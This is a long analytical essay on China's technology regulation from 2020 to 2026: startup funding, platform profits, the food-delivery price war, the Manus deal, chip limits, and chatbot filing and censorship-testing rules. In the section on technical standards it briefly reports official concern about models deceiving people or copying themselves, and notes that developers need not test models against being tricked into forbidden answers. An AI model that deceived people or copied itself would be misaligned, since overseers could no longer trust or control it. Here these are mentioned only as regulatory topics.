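A much more alarming figure spread in September 2024, after the Financial Times reported that the number of new Chinese startups had fallen from 51,302 in 2018 to 1,202 in 2023. Only 260 had been founded so far in 2024, according to Jason Ma's Fortune article *China's startup scene is dead as investors pull out* (2024). The data came from IT Juzi, a Beijing research firm whose database Rong and colleagues also used.

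IT Juzi's founder, Wen Feixiang, rejected that use of the figures. She said that her firm selects which companies to include and often records new ones late (Xu, 2024, *Insiders Deny Report of 98% Dive in Chinese Startups Last Year*). The delay alone would make the number of new companies appear to collapse, because by September 2024 IT Juzi had had about six years to notice a company founded in 2018 but less than two to notice one founded in 2023.

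The Rong study's data confirm that IT Juzi misses many companies. Between February 2020 and January 2022, IT Juzi listed 7,484 new companies, while a second database, Jingzhun, listed 19,196. The economists combined the two because IT Juzi's coverage was too small. Using only IT Juzi's startups, they estimated that the number of new firms fell by about 12 percent, with weaker statistical support.

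Late recording is less of a problem for their method than for the newspaper's comparison, because a delay that affects all industries equally cancels out. It would not cancel out if databases tend to add startups when they raise money. New firms in platform industries would then be less likely to be recorded when funding there fell, and some of the measured fall in entry would be the fall in investment counted again.

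Li Jinxiang, the founder of the data company Rhino Data, told Xu that about 10 million companies of all kinds formed in 2023, 48 percent more than in 2018, while 12,666 companies received private equity investment, 36 percent fewer. The first figure is too broad to show much about technology startups, since it presumably includes shops and restaurants. The second is more relevant and suggests a serious decline, though one far smaller than 98 percent. Li added that only 30 percent of the funded companies had disclosed their investment, and that manufacturers selling to other businesses had less reason to seek publicity than consumer internet companies did before 2018.

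Investors became much more reluctant. Venture funding fell from both foreign and domestic sources, according to Axios' *China's venture capital collapse* (2024). The economics blog Marginal Revolution argued in *China estimate and debate of the day* (2024) that generous government support had helped create far too many startups, so the decline was less bad than it sounded but still bad.

The timing of the decline in venture fundraising doesn't suggest that the platform campaign was the main cause. Yuan venture funds had their best year in 2017, when they raised nearly $125 billion, and dollar funds had theirs in 2022, after most of the campaign. In 2024, yuan funds had raised about $5.4 billion by September and dollar funds less than $1 billion. By then state funds supplied about 80 percent of the capital in the market, and some demanded their money back when a startup failed or did not list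 its shares in time. Investors also wanted founders to be personally liable. These terms could discourage founders regardless of the platform rules.

### The rules or their sudden arrival

Rong and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to regulatory uncertainty. Investors could not tell which business models the authorities would still accept once a startup had grown. Angela Zhang also blames erratic policy for unnerving investors. If they are right, the same rules might have done less damage with more warning and steadier enforcement.

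Uncertainty about enforcement could explain the decline in early-stage funding, but so could investors' dislike of the rules themselves. Early investors wait longest to sell their shares, so unpredictable enforcement and a permanent limit on acquisitions would both hurt them most. The economists inferred uncertainty from investors' behavior and had no separate measure of it in the draft.

The Guidelines were less of a surprise than the economists suggest. The draft had been public for almost three months, and within eight days of its release a law firm explained it to clients in *China's Draft Anti-Monopoly Guidelines on Platform Economy* (2020). Yet investment in the platform industries showed no significant relative fall in November, December or January. Investors may not have worried about the draft until they saw that the government was serious. But deals can take months to complete,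 so those completed that winter may have begun before the draft appeared, and February's fall could be a delayed response to the draft or to the Alibaba investigation.

American evidence shows that antitrust enforcement doesn't always deter investors. In 2013 the US Justice Department closed four of its seven antitrust field offices to save money. Wentian Zhang's *The Effect of Antitrust Enforcement on Venture Capital Investments* (2024) compared startups that were now farther from an office with startups whose distance hadn't changed. Annual venture investment per startup fell by 17 percent in the areas with less enforcement, and startups there applied for at least 12.5 percent fewer patents. The effect was strongest in concentrated industries, where dominant companies can more easily exclude newcomers.

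This is what Zhou Xiang's prediction for China would imply, with the direction reversed. The American offices did routine work against cartels, bid-rigging and other abuses, and closing them didn't signal that the government had turned against an industry. Antitrust enforcement can therefore help startups. But the comparison doesn't prove that China's rules would have helped them if officials had introduced the rules more calmly, because acting against local cartels is different from restricting startups' largest buyers and backers.

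Rules can also do harm when companies expect them. The EU adopted its privacy law two years before enforcing it, and Rong and colleagues say researchers have documented similar unintended effects there. Their own study measures the combined effect of China's rules and how they were introduced, because every platform industry experienced both at once. To separate the two, economists would need a case where similar rules were introduced more predictably. SAMR may have started one in November 2025, when it asked for public comments on draft antitrust compliance guidelines for platforms. Cheng (2025), in *China issues draft antitrust compliance guidelines for internet platforms*, described the guidelines as part of a move towards more standardised and transparent oversight.

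## How Chinese technology companies have fared since 2022

Rong and colleagues followed startups only until January 2022. Judging whether the platform campaign did lasting damage requires evidence from later years, and most of that evidence concerns the big platforms that survived.

### Measuring competitiveness

The quickest way to compare Chinese technology companies with their American peers is by market value. Alibaba was worth roughly $630 billion at the end of 2020, nearly two-fifths of Amazon's value. Five years later it was worth about $350 billion, a seventh of Amazon's. Tencent was worth about $700 billion on both dates, while Meta grew from slightly more than that to over $1.6 trillion.

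The Chinese platforms clearly fell behind, but the campaign can explain only part of the gap. Alibaba and Tencent both went through it, and Alibaba did worse partly because Pinduoduo and ByteDance took many of its shoppers. American companies' market values also reflect an AI boom that had nothing to do with Chinese antitrust policy. Nusca (2026) reported in the Fortune newsletter *China restricts travel for top AI talent* that in May 2026 the memory-chip maker Micron joined 11 other US companies worth more than $1 trillion, after its share price rose more than sixfold in about eight months.

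The table shows the companies' own figures for profit and investment in the third quarter of 2026, in billions of yuan, with changes from a year earlier.

| | Alibaba | Tencent | Meituan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 271.5 (+10%) | 207.3 (+8%) | 115.6 (+21.6%) |
| Operating profit or loss | 29.1 (+443%) | 59.1 (−7%) | 2.7 (from a loss) |
| Net profit | 19.9, adjusted (+92%) | 63.6 (+0.8%) | 2.1 (from a loss of 18.6) |
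| Investment | 50.5 on infrastructure | 65.1 in capital spending (+226%); 32.4 on research (+42%) | 7.7 on research (+11.3%) |

The 443 percent rise in Alibaba's operating profit is less impressive than it looks. The Chinese business outlet Yicai reported a profit of 29.1 billion yuan, which implies only about 5.4 billion a year earlier, at the height of a price war in food delivery. Adjusted net profit was also well below the 26.6 billion that analysts had forecast, according to Securities Times. AI is the stronger part of the business, with revenue from AI cloud and computing services up 53 percent to 61 billion yuan. Alibaba is paying heavily for that growth. Куликова (2026), in *Выручка Alibaba превысила $40 млрд в III квартале 2026 года*, put its infrastructure spending at 50.5 billion yuan, and the company had a free cash outflow of 34.5 billion.

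AI is reducing current profit at Tencent too. Operating profit would have risen 8 percent without its new AI products, according to DoNews' *腾讯Q3营收同比增长8%，加速推进AI化变革* (2026). Compared with the adjusted profit in Tencent's results, that implies the new products cost the company about 15 billion yuan in three months. Profit can therefore fall while a company's competitive position improves, and a company that stopped investing in AI would look healthier for a while.

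PDD, which owns Pinduoduo and the overseas shopping app Temu, earned 29.3 billion yuan on revenue of 108.3 billion in the third quarter of 2025, a much higher margin than Alibaba had a year later. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, is private and publishes no quarterly accounts. Reuters reported in August 2025 that its second-quarter revenue was about $48 billion, slightly more than Meta's, and that an employee share buyback would value the company at more than $330 billion. Meta was worth over five times as much. ByteDance's valuation was lower partly because its shares are hard to sell and partly because of political risk. That risk came from Washington as well as Beijing, since Congress had ordered ByteDance to sell TikTok's US business or close it.

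Foreign governments also affect sales abroad. Temu's business model suffered in 2025 when the United States ended its customs exemption for small Chinese parcels. Tencent's games revenue outside China fell 9 percent from a year earlier to 18.9 billion yuan in the third quarter of 2026, which Tencent attributed to unusually strong sales in the earlier period. *连续13个季度三位数增长，阿里AI商业化进入收获期* (程, 2026) reported that Alibaba's international retail business was losing less money and its wholesale business was growing. *美团2026年Q3财报* (勃潺, 2026) reported that Meituan's overseas delivery service, Keeta, had become profitable in Hong Kong and Saudi Arabia and had reached 32 Brazilian cities.

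So the campaign did not cripple the big platforms, but it may have held them back a great deal. Without it, they might have been larger, moved into AI earlier, or both. Alibaba's research spending fell after its fine, shortly before ChatGPT's release, which was a bad time to cut research. The current surge in spending isn't evidence that the campaign helped, because Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft have all made the same turn towards AI infrastructure without a similar campaign.

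### Routine supervision

The leadership began to end the campaign in April 2022, when the Politburo, with Shanghai under lockdown, called on officials to complete the "rectification" of platforms and move to routine supervision. That December, the annual economic conference promised to support platforms in leading development, creating jobs and competing internationally. Regulators still fined Ant Group about 7.1 billion yuan in July 2023, but within days Premier Li Qiang met platform executives and asked for more predictable regulation. In August 2024, SAMR announced that Alibaba had completed its three years of supervised compliance.

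On 17 February 2025 Xi held a meeting with private entrepreneurs in Beijing. Jack Ma sat in the front row but did not give a speech. Tencent's Pony Ma, Meituan's Wang Xing and DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng also attended. Xi told them that the private sector's difficulties were temporary and could be overcome. He told officials to pay overdue bills and stop arbitrary fines, charges and inspections. A law promoting the private economy took effect three months later. It gave private companies a legal basis for complaining about such treatment, but Chinese courts rarely restrain the leadership itself.

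Officials describe all this as the next stage of a successful policy. They say the campaign corrected the platforms' abuses, and steady oversight would now restore confidence so that companies would invest and hire. Singer and Sheehan's cycle is a less flattering explanation, in which a weak economy and a technological gap made the leaders need the companies again. The two accounts predict much the same behaviour in 2022 and 2023, but they differ more about February 2025, when DeepSeek had just given the leaders a reason for confidence. It is impossible to isolate the meeting's effect on share prices, because investors were already buying Chinese technology shares in response to DeepSeek.

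Routine supervision was supposed to reduce regulatory uncertainty. In January 2026, SAMR began investigating Trip.com, China's largest online travel company, for abuse of dominance. Trip.com's New York shares fell by about 17 percent in a day, more than Alibaba's had on the day SAMR announced its investigation of Alibaba. Investors might have been expecting lost profits rather than an unpredictable penalty, since Trip.com depends on hotel bookings more than Alibaba depends on any one practice. Still, after five years of guidelines and promises, shareholders evidently did not treat an antitrust investigation as routine.

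### The food-delivery price war

Officials have a better case that regulation rescues companies in food delivery. They use the word *neijuan*, usually translated as "involution", for competition so intense that everyone works harder and nobody gains, and subsidised meals became their main example.

Delivery itself usually loses money. The Chinese business site Huxiu analyzed Meituan's accounts for 2021, when the company delivered 14.4 billion orders. Delivery fees brought in 54.2 billion yuan and delivery cost 68.2 billion, a loss of about one yuan per order. But advertisements in the app and commissions from restaurants produced a profit of 20.2 billion yuan, which left 6.2 billion for the food-delivery business as a whole, or 6.4 percent of its revenue. A competitor has to lose money on billions of deliveries before it has enough customers for advertising and commissions to cover the losses.

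JD.com began competing with Meituan in food delivery in February 2025, and Alibaba joined in the spring with a larger effort on its Taobao app. Both wanted delivery customers partly because people who order lunch every day may also buy groceries, medicine and phones for delivery within the hour. The companies spent a total of more than 200 billion yuan on the price war, according to National Business Daily. Meituan lost 18.6 billion yuan in the third quarter of 2025, its first quarterly loss in almost three years.

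Meituan also lost market share, though reports differ on how much. Huxiu cites estimates that it had 65 to 67 percent of the market in 2024 and writes that its share fell below 50 percent. National Business Daily reports that it kept more than half of orders throughout, and over 60 percent by value, because its rivals' subsidies mostly attracted people buying cheap drinks. On either account, the price war weakened Meituan's dominance more than SAMR's 2021 fine had. The accompanying ban on exclusive deals may have contributed, since it made it easier for restaurants to join JD.com and Alibaba, but nobody seems to have measured its effect.

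Regulators intervened gradually. SAMR summoned the three companies in May and July 2025 and told them to compete rationally. An amended competition law, in force from October, barred platforms from making merchants sell below cost. In December SAMR announced a voluntary national standard for delivery platforms covering fees, promotions and the treatment of couriers, and presented it as a remedy for disorderly competition. In January 2026 SAMR and the CAC issued rules on the terms that online marketplaces impose on merchants, limiting platforms' power to push them into promotions. The same month, regulators began the antitrust investigation of food delivery that Meituan's and Alibaba's shareholders welcomed.

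By the third quarter of 2026, Meituan was profitable again. Its chief executive, Wang Xing, said food delivery had reached a turning point, with customers spending more per order, cheap orders shrinking as a share of the total, and subsidies becoming more rational, according to 凤凰网's *美团Q3营收1156亿超预期，调整后净利18.5亿扭亏但略逊预期* (2026). But the recovery is incomplete. Huxiu puts Meituan's operating margin at 2.4 percent, compared with 12.3 percent before the food delivery war.

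The sequence of events fits the official argument, but the companies had their own reasons to stop. Alibaba was losing money on food delivery while it needed cash for data centres, and even a very rich company would eventually tire of funding such subsidies. Regulators may have mattered most by assuring each company that its rivals would stop too. A company that cuts subsidies alone loses customers, so all three may continue even if each would prefer to stop. In most countries, it would be illegal for the companies to agree among themselves to raise prices, but a regulator can legally achieve a similar result by telling all three to cut back.

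The intervention rescues shareholders, and probably restaurants that had to share the cost of discounts, but customers pay more. A defender would answer that subsidies that push prices below cost can drive out rivals and leave a monopolist free to raise prices later. This is a real danger when a rich company attacks a poor one. In this case, the incumbent, Meituan, was losing share to two companies with plenty of money, and it is the most likely to benefit from a truce.

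The rescue would be a complement in the sense used here if the companies invested the money they saved. Two hundred billion yuan would pay for about a year of Alibaba's infrastructure spending at the current rate. Alibaba may have redirected some of its savings to infrastructure, since Yicai reports that smaller delivery losses offset part of the rise in that spending. But Wang Xing told investors that Meituan's capital spending on AI would probably fall in 2027, partly because the company had already secured some of its computing power. Meituan's research budget has also grown more slowly than its revenue.

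In July 2026, new injury insurance for couriers became compulsory nationwide. Meituan's managers said it had helped to reduce profit per order that quarter, but by September profit per order was already above the second quarter's average. The insurance, a known cost that every competitor has to pay, did far less harm than the price war, and it gave couriers injury cover.

### Manus and the limits on leaving

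The reconciliation between the Party and technology companies has been weakest where companies want to sell technology they developed in China to foreign buyers. Manus, a startup founded in China, makes an AI agent that runs on Western models. In July 2025 it closed its Chinese offices and moved to Singapore. *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus* (Crellin, 2026) explains that the move let Manus avoid both US restrictions on investing in Chinese AI and Chinese restrictions on sending technology and capital abroad. Meta announced in December that it would buy the company for more than $2 billion.

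Chinese authorities began examining Meta's acquisition of Manus almost immediately, and in March 2026 they barred the co-founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, from leaving the country, according to The Next Web's *China orders Meta to unwind its $2 billion acquisition of Manus* (2026). On 27 April the NDRC issued a one-sentence order prohibiting the investment and requiring the parties to withdraw from the deal. The transaction had closed months before, and Meta had already integrated Manus's operations, according to the law firm O'Melveny (2026). The NDRC is responsible for promoting growth, so founders can't assume that only the security agencies will block their deals.

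The NDRC cited only "laws and regulations", so other startups had to guess whether it objected to the buyer's nationality, the technology or the attempt to leave China before the sale. Bloomberg Law's *China Blocks Meta's $2 Billion Acquisition of AI Firm Manus* (2026) predicted that the ruling would chill the Chinese AI sector. Rules on outbound investment that followed in June let the government review transfers of assets abroad and order investors to sell their shares, but The Jerusalem Post reported that the rules didn't specify which kinds of deal would be banned.

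Manus itself has done well. In June, its early backers, including Tencent, planned to buy it back for about $2 billion (The Business Times, *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta*, 2026). In October, it raised more than $500 million at a reported valuation of $4 billion, twice what Meta had paid (Deutscher, *AI agent developer Manus raises $500M+ at reported $4B valuation*, 2026). An investor could take this as a sign that the order did little damage.

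However, Manus's annualised revenue grew much faster than its valuation, from $100 million at the time of Meta's purchase to about $500 million in June, according to AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026). Meta therefore paid about 20 times revenue, and the October investors paid about 8 times. Such multiples normally fall as a company grows, and buyers pay extra for full control, so the drop doesn't measure the cost of the NDRC's order. But the order could still have caused a substantial loss even though the valuation doubled.

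The main change for investors is how they can get their money out. It is now doubtful that any important Chinese AI startup, even one based abroad, can be sold to an American technology company. A listing in Hong Kong remains possible, but Manus won't begin that process before 2027. Funds that expect to wait longer will pay less for shares or choose other startups, much as early-stage investors did in 2021 with startups in markets close to the platforms' businesses.

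Founders and engineers also face limits on foreign travel. In early 2025 some DeepSeek employees had reportedly handed in their passports. By May 2026 government agencies were requiring people in advanced AI work at private companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, to get approval before travelling abroad, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026). It is unclear which jobs or ranks are covered. The Taiwanese outlet Newtalk, citing Bloomberg, reported that in September the authorities extended the requirement to the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives, even for short trips.

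Exit rules that took effect on 15 September allow the Commerce Ministry and other central authorities to stop a citizen from leaving China if the person has broken export-control or similar rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security. Song and Guan, of the law firm Han Kun, stress that a person's job or employer alone is not sufficient grounds. The reported travel approvals, by contrast, seem to apply to people because of the work they do. The translation by Sinocism, a newsletter on Chinese politics, gives no maximum length for this exit ban, though it gives a maximum of three years for others in the same article. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, said that outsiders would learn how the government uses its powers only from actual cases, according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026).

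These limits probably keep some expertise in China for now, but over time they could drive it away. The Ukrainian site InternetUA, summarising Bloomberg's report, said specialists with international ambitions must choose between staying in China and leaving early in their careers, before they become important enough to restrict. A student in California who reads about passports and family approvals has a reason not to come home. No one has yet counted how many have decided not to return, and the loss would not appear in any company's accounts for years.

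### Chips or rules

In late 2026 the strongest publicly available AI models are American. The testing company Artificial Analysis ranked Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon first, second and third in November. The best models whose weights anyone can download are Chinese, and they are some months behind the American leaders. Tencent's Hy4 was the highest-placed Chinese model on the Agent Arena ranking when it appeared in November. Alibaba released Qwen4-Max, which has 2.4 trillion parameters, and even the food-delivery company Meituan has its own large model.

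The gap is in the underlying models as well as in finished chatbots. A shortage of chips fits this pattern better than Chinese AI rules do, because computing power affects every model a company trains, wherever it is released. If the rules were the main cause, the gap should be smallest in work they barely affect, such as training models.

New US licensing rules for chips rented abroad took effect on 19 November 2026, and Moonshot's plans give a rough idea of how large the effect could be. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported in November that the company expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. A delay of about six months per model would be several times longer than most paperwork takes, and unlike a late filing, it would also delay the next generation of models.

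This worst-case forecast comes from people close to one company, and it concerns how often Moonshot releases models, not how good they are. Companies would also adapt. Meituan says it developed its latest model, LongCat-2.5, on Chinese chips, and Alibaba plans to start mass-producing its new Zhenwu V900 AI chip in early 2027. Neither fact shows that domestic chips can replace Nvidia's at the scale the leading laboratories need. Tencent and Alibaba together spent well over 100 billion yuan on capital investment in one quarter, so good chips are apparently scarcer for them than money.

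Chinese regulation may still explain some of the gap indirectly. Founders who left for Singapore and investors who stayed away after 2021 aren't helping to develop Chinese models today. The Chinese government, as well as the American one, has also limited the supply of chips. In 2025 the CAC questioned Nvidia about the security of its H20 chip and reportedly told large Chinese companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip, because the government wanted them to use domestic suppliers. Companies that would have preferred the American chips had to train their models on others.

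## Rules for chatbots, companions and agents, 2023 to 2026

China's chatbot rules apply mainly to the models a company offers to the public, whereas a shortage of chips affects every model it trains. The CAC's draft of 11 April 2023 set conditions for training data that no developer could have met, but regulators softened them before issuing the Interim Measures three months later.

### The draft and the final text

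The table draws on two translations, DigiChina's *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* (2023) and the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) from AGORA, a database of AI laws.

| | April draft | Interim Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Research, development and use of generative AI, and services to the public | Services to the public only |
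| Training data | Companies must ensure that data is true, accurate, objective and diverse | Companies must take "effective measures" to improve these qualities |
| Output | Must be true and accurate | "Effective measures" to make it more accurate and reliable |
| Security assessment | Before any public service | For services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people |
| After banned output | Retrain the model within three months | Stop it, correct the model and report to the authorities, with no deadline for retraining |
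| Dependence on AI | Protect all users | Protect minors |
| Profiling users from what they type | Banned | No specific ban |
| New fines | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | None |
| Issued by | CAC | CAC, NDRC and five other agencies |

The demand for true and accurate training data was the hardest to meet. Language models are trained on vast amounts of text, including novels, rumours and arguments, so nobody could guarantee that all of it was true and objective. Early Chinese models also built on foreign ones such as Meta's Llama, whose training data included Reddit and Wikipedia pages that China censors. The Star reported that the original rule would have set Chinese companies back by months. This is only an estimate of a discarded rule's effect, but it suggests how much the companies gained from the change.

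The draft's clause on scope was ambiguous. DigiChina's translation applies it to research and development in general, but the Chinese can also mean only development that leads to a public service. The final text resolved this by exempting companies and research institutions that have not offered a service to the public, so they can experiment with a model or use it internally without filing it with the CAC. If a company later opens a model to the public, however, the data rules still cover how it trained that model.

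Replacing "ensure" with "effective measures" lowered compliance costs but made the rules vaguer. A developer knew that it could not meet the old standard. It had a chance of meeting the new one but could not be sure which measures an official would consider effective, and some uncertainty remained until the technical standards appeared the next year.

Some changes removed protections for users. Adults lost the protection against dependence on chatbots, and regulators dropped the ban on profiling. Regulators conceded much less on politics. They deleted a catch-all clause about content that might upset the economic or social order, but added a ban on harming the nation's image and a duty to report illegal content to the authorities. Dropping the 100,000 yuan fine (about $14,000) made little difference, because the amount was small and regulators kept the power to suspend a service.

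### Who pressed for the changes

Baidu had reason to object because it had released an invitation-only version of its chatbot, Ernie Bot, a month before the draft. It quietly lobbied for softer rules, according to the Carnegie Endowment history. Scholars argued publicly, holding roundtables and publishing articles that proposed changes to particular clauses. Wang Liming, a prominent law professor, wrote that the greatest danger for China was falling behind technologically. Zhang Linghan made a similar argument after the final text came out.

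The CAC accepted comments until 10 May and issued the final text with the other agencies on 13 July. Zou and Zhang (2025), in *Navigating China's regulatory approach to generative artificial intelligence and large language models*, link the final text's narrower scope and lighter duties to those comments. They also note that a law passed by the national legislature can take several years. Because the procedure was quick, companies soon knew which rules they had to follow, but critics had only a month to respond.

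The NDRC signed the final text directly after the CAC, which suggests that the planners had a strong interest in the rules. A new article encourages companies to share computing resources and provides for more public training data. The NDRC may have written that article, but this is only a guess, based on the kind of provision an economic planning ministry would favour.

Many of the scholars' suggestions appear in the final version, which is reasonable evidence that they had some influence. How much is harder to judge, because the leadership had its own reasons to be lenient that summer: the economy was weak and American chatbots were ahead. The CAC may also have expected to soften its strict draft when it published it.

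### Filing, step by step

The Interim Measures refer companies to the registration procedure for recommendation algorithms, which allowed them to register up to ten working days after launch, but the CAC built a much more demanding process for chatbots. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, by Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk, describes that process based on 2024 interviews with Chinese lawyers who had guided companies through it.

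A company usually begins with the older algorithm registration, which is largely a formality. If its product is open to the public, it must then file the model too. To do this, it sends the provincial office of the CAC a security self-assessment, its user agreement, its data-labeling rules, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions.

The company also creates accounts so that officials can question the model before launch. Some lawyers said the CAC hires outside agencies to do the questioning. If the answers are unsatisfactory, the company adjusts the model and officials test it again, sometimes for several rounds. Sources differ on whether provincial offices run their own tests or just forward the documents to the central CAC. The central CAC periodically publishes the list of services that have passed.

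Developers whose apps only call a model that has already passed can use an easier process, in which they register with the local CAC office and rely on the model's existing filing. Tech Jacks Solutions, a commercial website, estimates that a full filing takes three to six months and a registration two to three. These figures are rough and can't be checked against official records, because the CAC publishes only the successful filings.

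Researchers have disagreed about whether this amounts to a licence. Angela Zhang wrote that many companies only had to register their assessments with local offices. Sheehan wrote that regulators withheld acceptance until they were satisfied with a model, which made registration work like a licence. The lawyers' accounts support Sheehan's view for chatbots open to the public. One lawyer said that a company can't really fail, since it can always revise the model and try again, but a startup could run out of money first.

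### What officials test for

Technical standards supply the detail that the Interim Measures lack. *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, by Bit Wise, explains the May 2024 draft of the most important standard, which lists 31 risks in five categories. The risks range from threats to national unity to discrimination and privacy violations. A developer has to filter its training data for such material, monitor what users type and check what the model produces.

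A developer also has to write at least 2,000 test questions and update them every month as censorship instructions change. The model must refuse more than 95 percent of the test questions that it should not answer. Tech Jacks Solutions also lists a set of at least 500 questions that the model should *not* refuse, which discourages developers from passing the test by making the model refuse every sensitive question.

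The technology company NetEase says provincial officials often want higher scores than the standard requires. It advises developers to write 5,000 to 10,000 questions and show a refusal rate of at least 97 percent. NetEase sells compliance services, so it benefits if developers are cautious. But the lawyers also described officials who treated the official threshold as only a starting point and kept testing a model until they were content with it.

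Political content gets the closest attention. The blocked-keyword list and the refusal questions cover only political and discriminatory material. Developers don't have to test whether the model can be tricked into giving a forbidden answer, so a model could pass the developer's own question test and still be easy to manipulate. The officials' tests might catch that, but outsiders don't know exactly which questions they contain.

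The standard says much less about extreme risks. An earlier technical document, AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)*, told companies to pay close attention to long-term risks. According to Bit Wise, these included a model deceiving people, copying itself or helping to make biological weapons. The document didn't explain how to test for these risks, and the draft national standard dropped the passage.

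The final standard has more detail than the draft on keeping personal information and copyrighted works out of training data unless developers have permission to use them, as CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence* notes. CSET doubts that regulators can enforce the stricter parts, because Chinese developers compete hard and release new models quickly.

The standard is formally a recommendation, but companies have little choice about following it when the officials who decide on their launches use it. Such standards are multiplying. An MIIT vice-minister said in August 2026 that China had nearly 200 key standards for AI, according to Xinhua's *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (2026).

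### From 64 services to 1,245

Approvals have sped up a great deal. The table gives running totals announced by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). The totals for 2024 and early 2025 come from Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List* and Xinhua's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025). The 2026 totals come from Yicai's *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) and the CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

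| Date | Services filed | Apps registered locally |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 64 | |
| End of 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| End of March 2025 | 346 | |
| End of June 2026 | 988 | 598 |
| End of October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

The CAC accepted about 20 services a month in 2024 and about 64 a month between July and October 2026. In August 2024 Zhuang Rongwen, then head of the CAC, promised to improve the process and reduce companies' costs, and one lawyer said the agency was struggling to keep up with the number of filings. So officials had their own reasons to simplify the work.

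But more approvals could mean that more companies applied. Without the number of applications, we can't tell whether the typical company now waits less time. The Chinese technology outlet 36Kr estimated in May 2024 that China had 305 large models, of which about 45 percent had filed successfully. Academic institutions had developed 60 of the 305 and may never have planned to offer them to the public. At most 56 percent of the remaining models had passed, and nobody knows how many of the others were waiting, had given up or had never applied.

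Foreign companies can also complete the filing. Apple's AI service completed one covering iPads and laptops, according to a headline listed with Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026). That doesn't mean an American chatbot could pass without changes to its answers.

### What the rules cost

Zhipu's warning to investors is the best-known evidence that the rules burden AI companies. The company said in its Hong Kong listing documents that the rules forced it to act as a gatekeeper against information the government considers illegal. It added that if regulators found it had fallen short, this "may expose us to significant legal, financial and operational consequences".

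In 2024 Zhipu spent about 2.2 billion yuan on research and development and 134 million on general administration. Even if legal work and paperwork for compliance had used up the whole administrative budget, they would have cost only 6 percent as much as research and development. However, some of the most expensive compliance work is probably part of the research budget, because engineers have to filter the data, build the classifiers that catch forbidden answers and retrain the model.

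Zhipu also earned about 84 percent of its 2024 revenue from models installed on customers' own systems, a part of the market that the rules affect less. Bit Wise suggested that the difficulty of filing might push companies towards business customers, or towards launching abroad while they waited for approval at home. The rules didn't push Zhipu towards business customers, since these installations made up an even larger share of its revenue in 2022, before the rules existed.

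Nobody seems to have measured the delay that filing causes across the industry. Companies can continue training while they wait, but a wait of three to six months would still be serious because a rival may release a better model in the meantime. The delay may also recur, because the draft standard requires a new assessment after "important" updates to a model and does not make clear which updates qualify.

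The effect on model quality is just as uncertain and probably depends on where a company applies the controls. Removing material from the training data prevents the model from learning it, while a separate filter blocks answers without changing what the model has learned. Alibaba made this argument in April 2024, when it asked regulators to be less strict about training data and rely more on restricting output.

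Some companies may already do what Alibaba wanted. Several lawyers told Bit Wise that the requirements to trace the source of training data are hard to enforce, and an anonymous technology worker in Beijing said that companies could hide non-compliant data from regulators. Doing so would limit the damage to their models, but they would risk punishment if officials found out.

DeepSeek succeeded under these rules, so they probably have not greatly reduced models' general ability. But users such as historians and journalists lose the most from refusals, and a chatbot's performance in mathematics or programming is weak evidence of how well it can help them.

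### What companies gain

The clearest benefit of the rules is that they gave developers a known route to market. In early 2023, developers did not know whether the state would allow public chatbots. A year later they had a list of documents, a minimum number of test questions and a target score, though provincial officials could ask for more.

The lighter registration for apps may help smaller companies most. The Interim Measures had grouped developers of underlying models and app makers together as "providers". Asia Society's *China's Emerging Approach to Regulating General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence* warned that heavy duties on model developers would favour large companies, and that heavy duties on app makers would lead to fewer apps. It also predicted that app makers would prefer models with compliance built in.

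The numbers fit that prediction. Between July and October 2026, local offices registered 357 apps that used filed models, while the CAC accepted 257 full filings. An app maker that rents a filed model avoids most of the testing. This also gives companies with filed models something to sell that newcomers lack, much as the EU's privacy law made large vendors more attractive to websites.

The rules are less clear for developers who publish their models for anyone to download. The Asia Society pointed out that the Interim Measures don't mention these developers separately, although a volunteer who releases a model can't monitor what strangers do with it. This gap evidently did not stop Chinese companies from publishing the best such models in the world, but hobbyists, unlike companies, usually can't afford lawyers.

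State media make a broader claim of success. China Daily's *AI focus shifts to application and regulation* (2026) reported that more than 700 million people in China used generative AI in June 2026, 98 million more than six months earlier. The authorities had issued around 20 AI-related regulations in the previous year. An employee of the AI company MiniMax praised official measures for their effect on practical use and security.

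The figures show that regulation has not kept Chinese people from using AI. They don't show that the rules attracted users, since use has also grown quickly in countries with far fewer rules. The MiniMax employee's praise is also weak evidence, because the company depends on regulators' approval and the employee was speaking to a state newspaper.

The Interim Measures also help protect Chinese developers from foreign competitors, because they let the CAC call for technical measures against foreign services that break Chinese rules. But a government could give its companies the same protection without making chatbots any safer.

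### Labels on AI-generated content

China's labelling rules developed more gradually than its chatbot rules. The 2023 rules on synthetic media already required labels, and the Interim Measures repeated the requirement. In August 2023 a standards committee published voluntary guidelines on how to label content. The CAC released a draft regulation and a draft mandatory standard in September 2024 and adopted the final rules in March 2025. They took effect that September.

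The main change over those two years was that a voluntary method became compulsory. Zou and Zhang explain that voluntary guidelines let regulators see how companies adopt a practice before making it mandatory. Companies also benefit, because they can try the method and argue about its flaws while mistakes have minor consequences. They then had about six months to prepare for the final rules.

The visible label can be as simple as the words "AI-generated" on a picture. Software can still read the embedded tag after the picture has left the app. A company can add both without retraining its model, and it can use the same tools for every product that generates the same kind of file.

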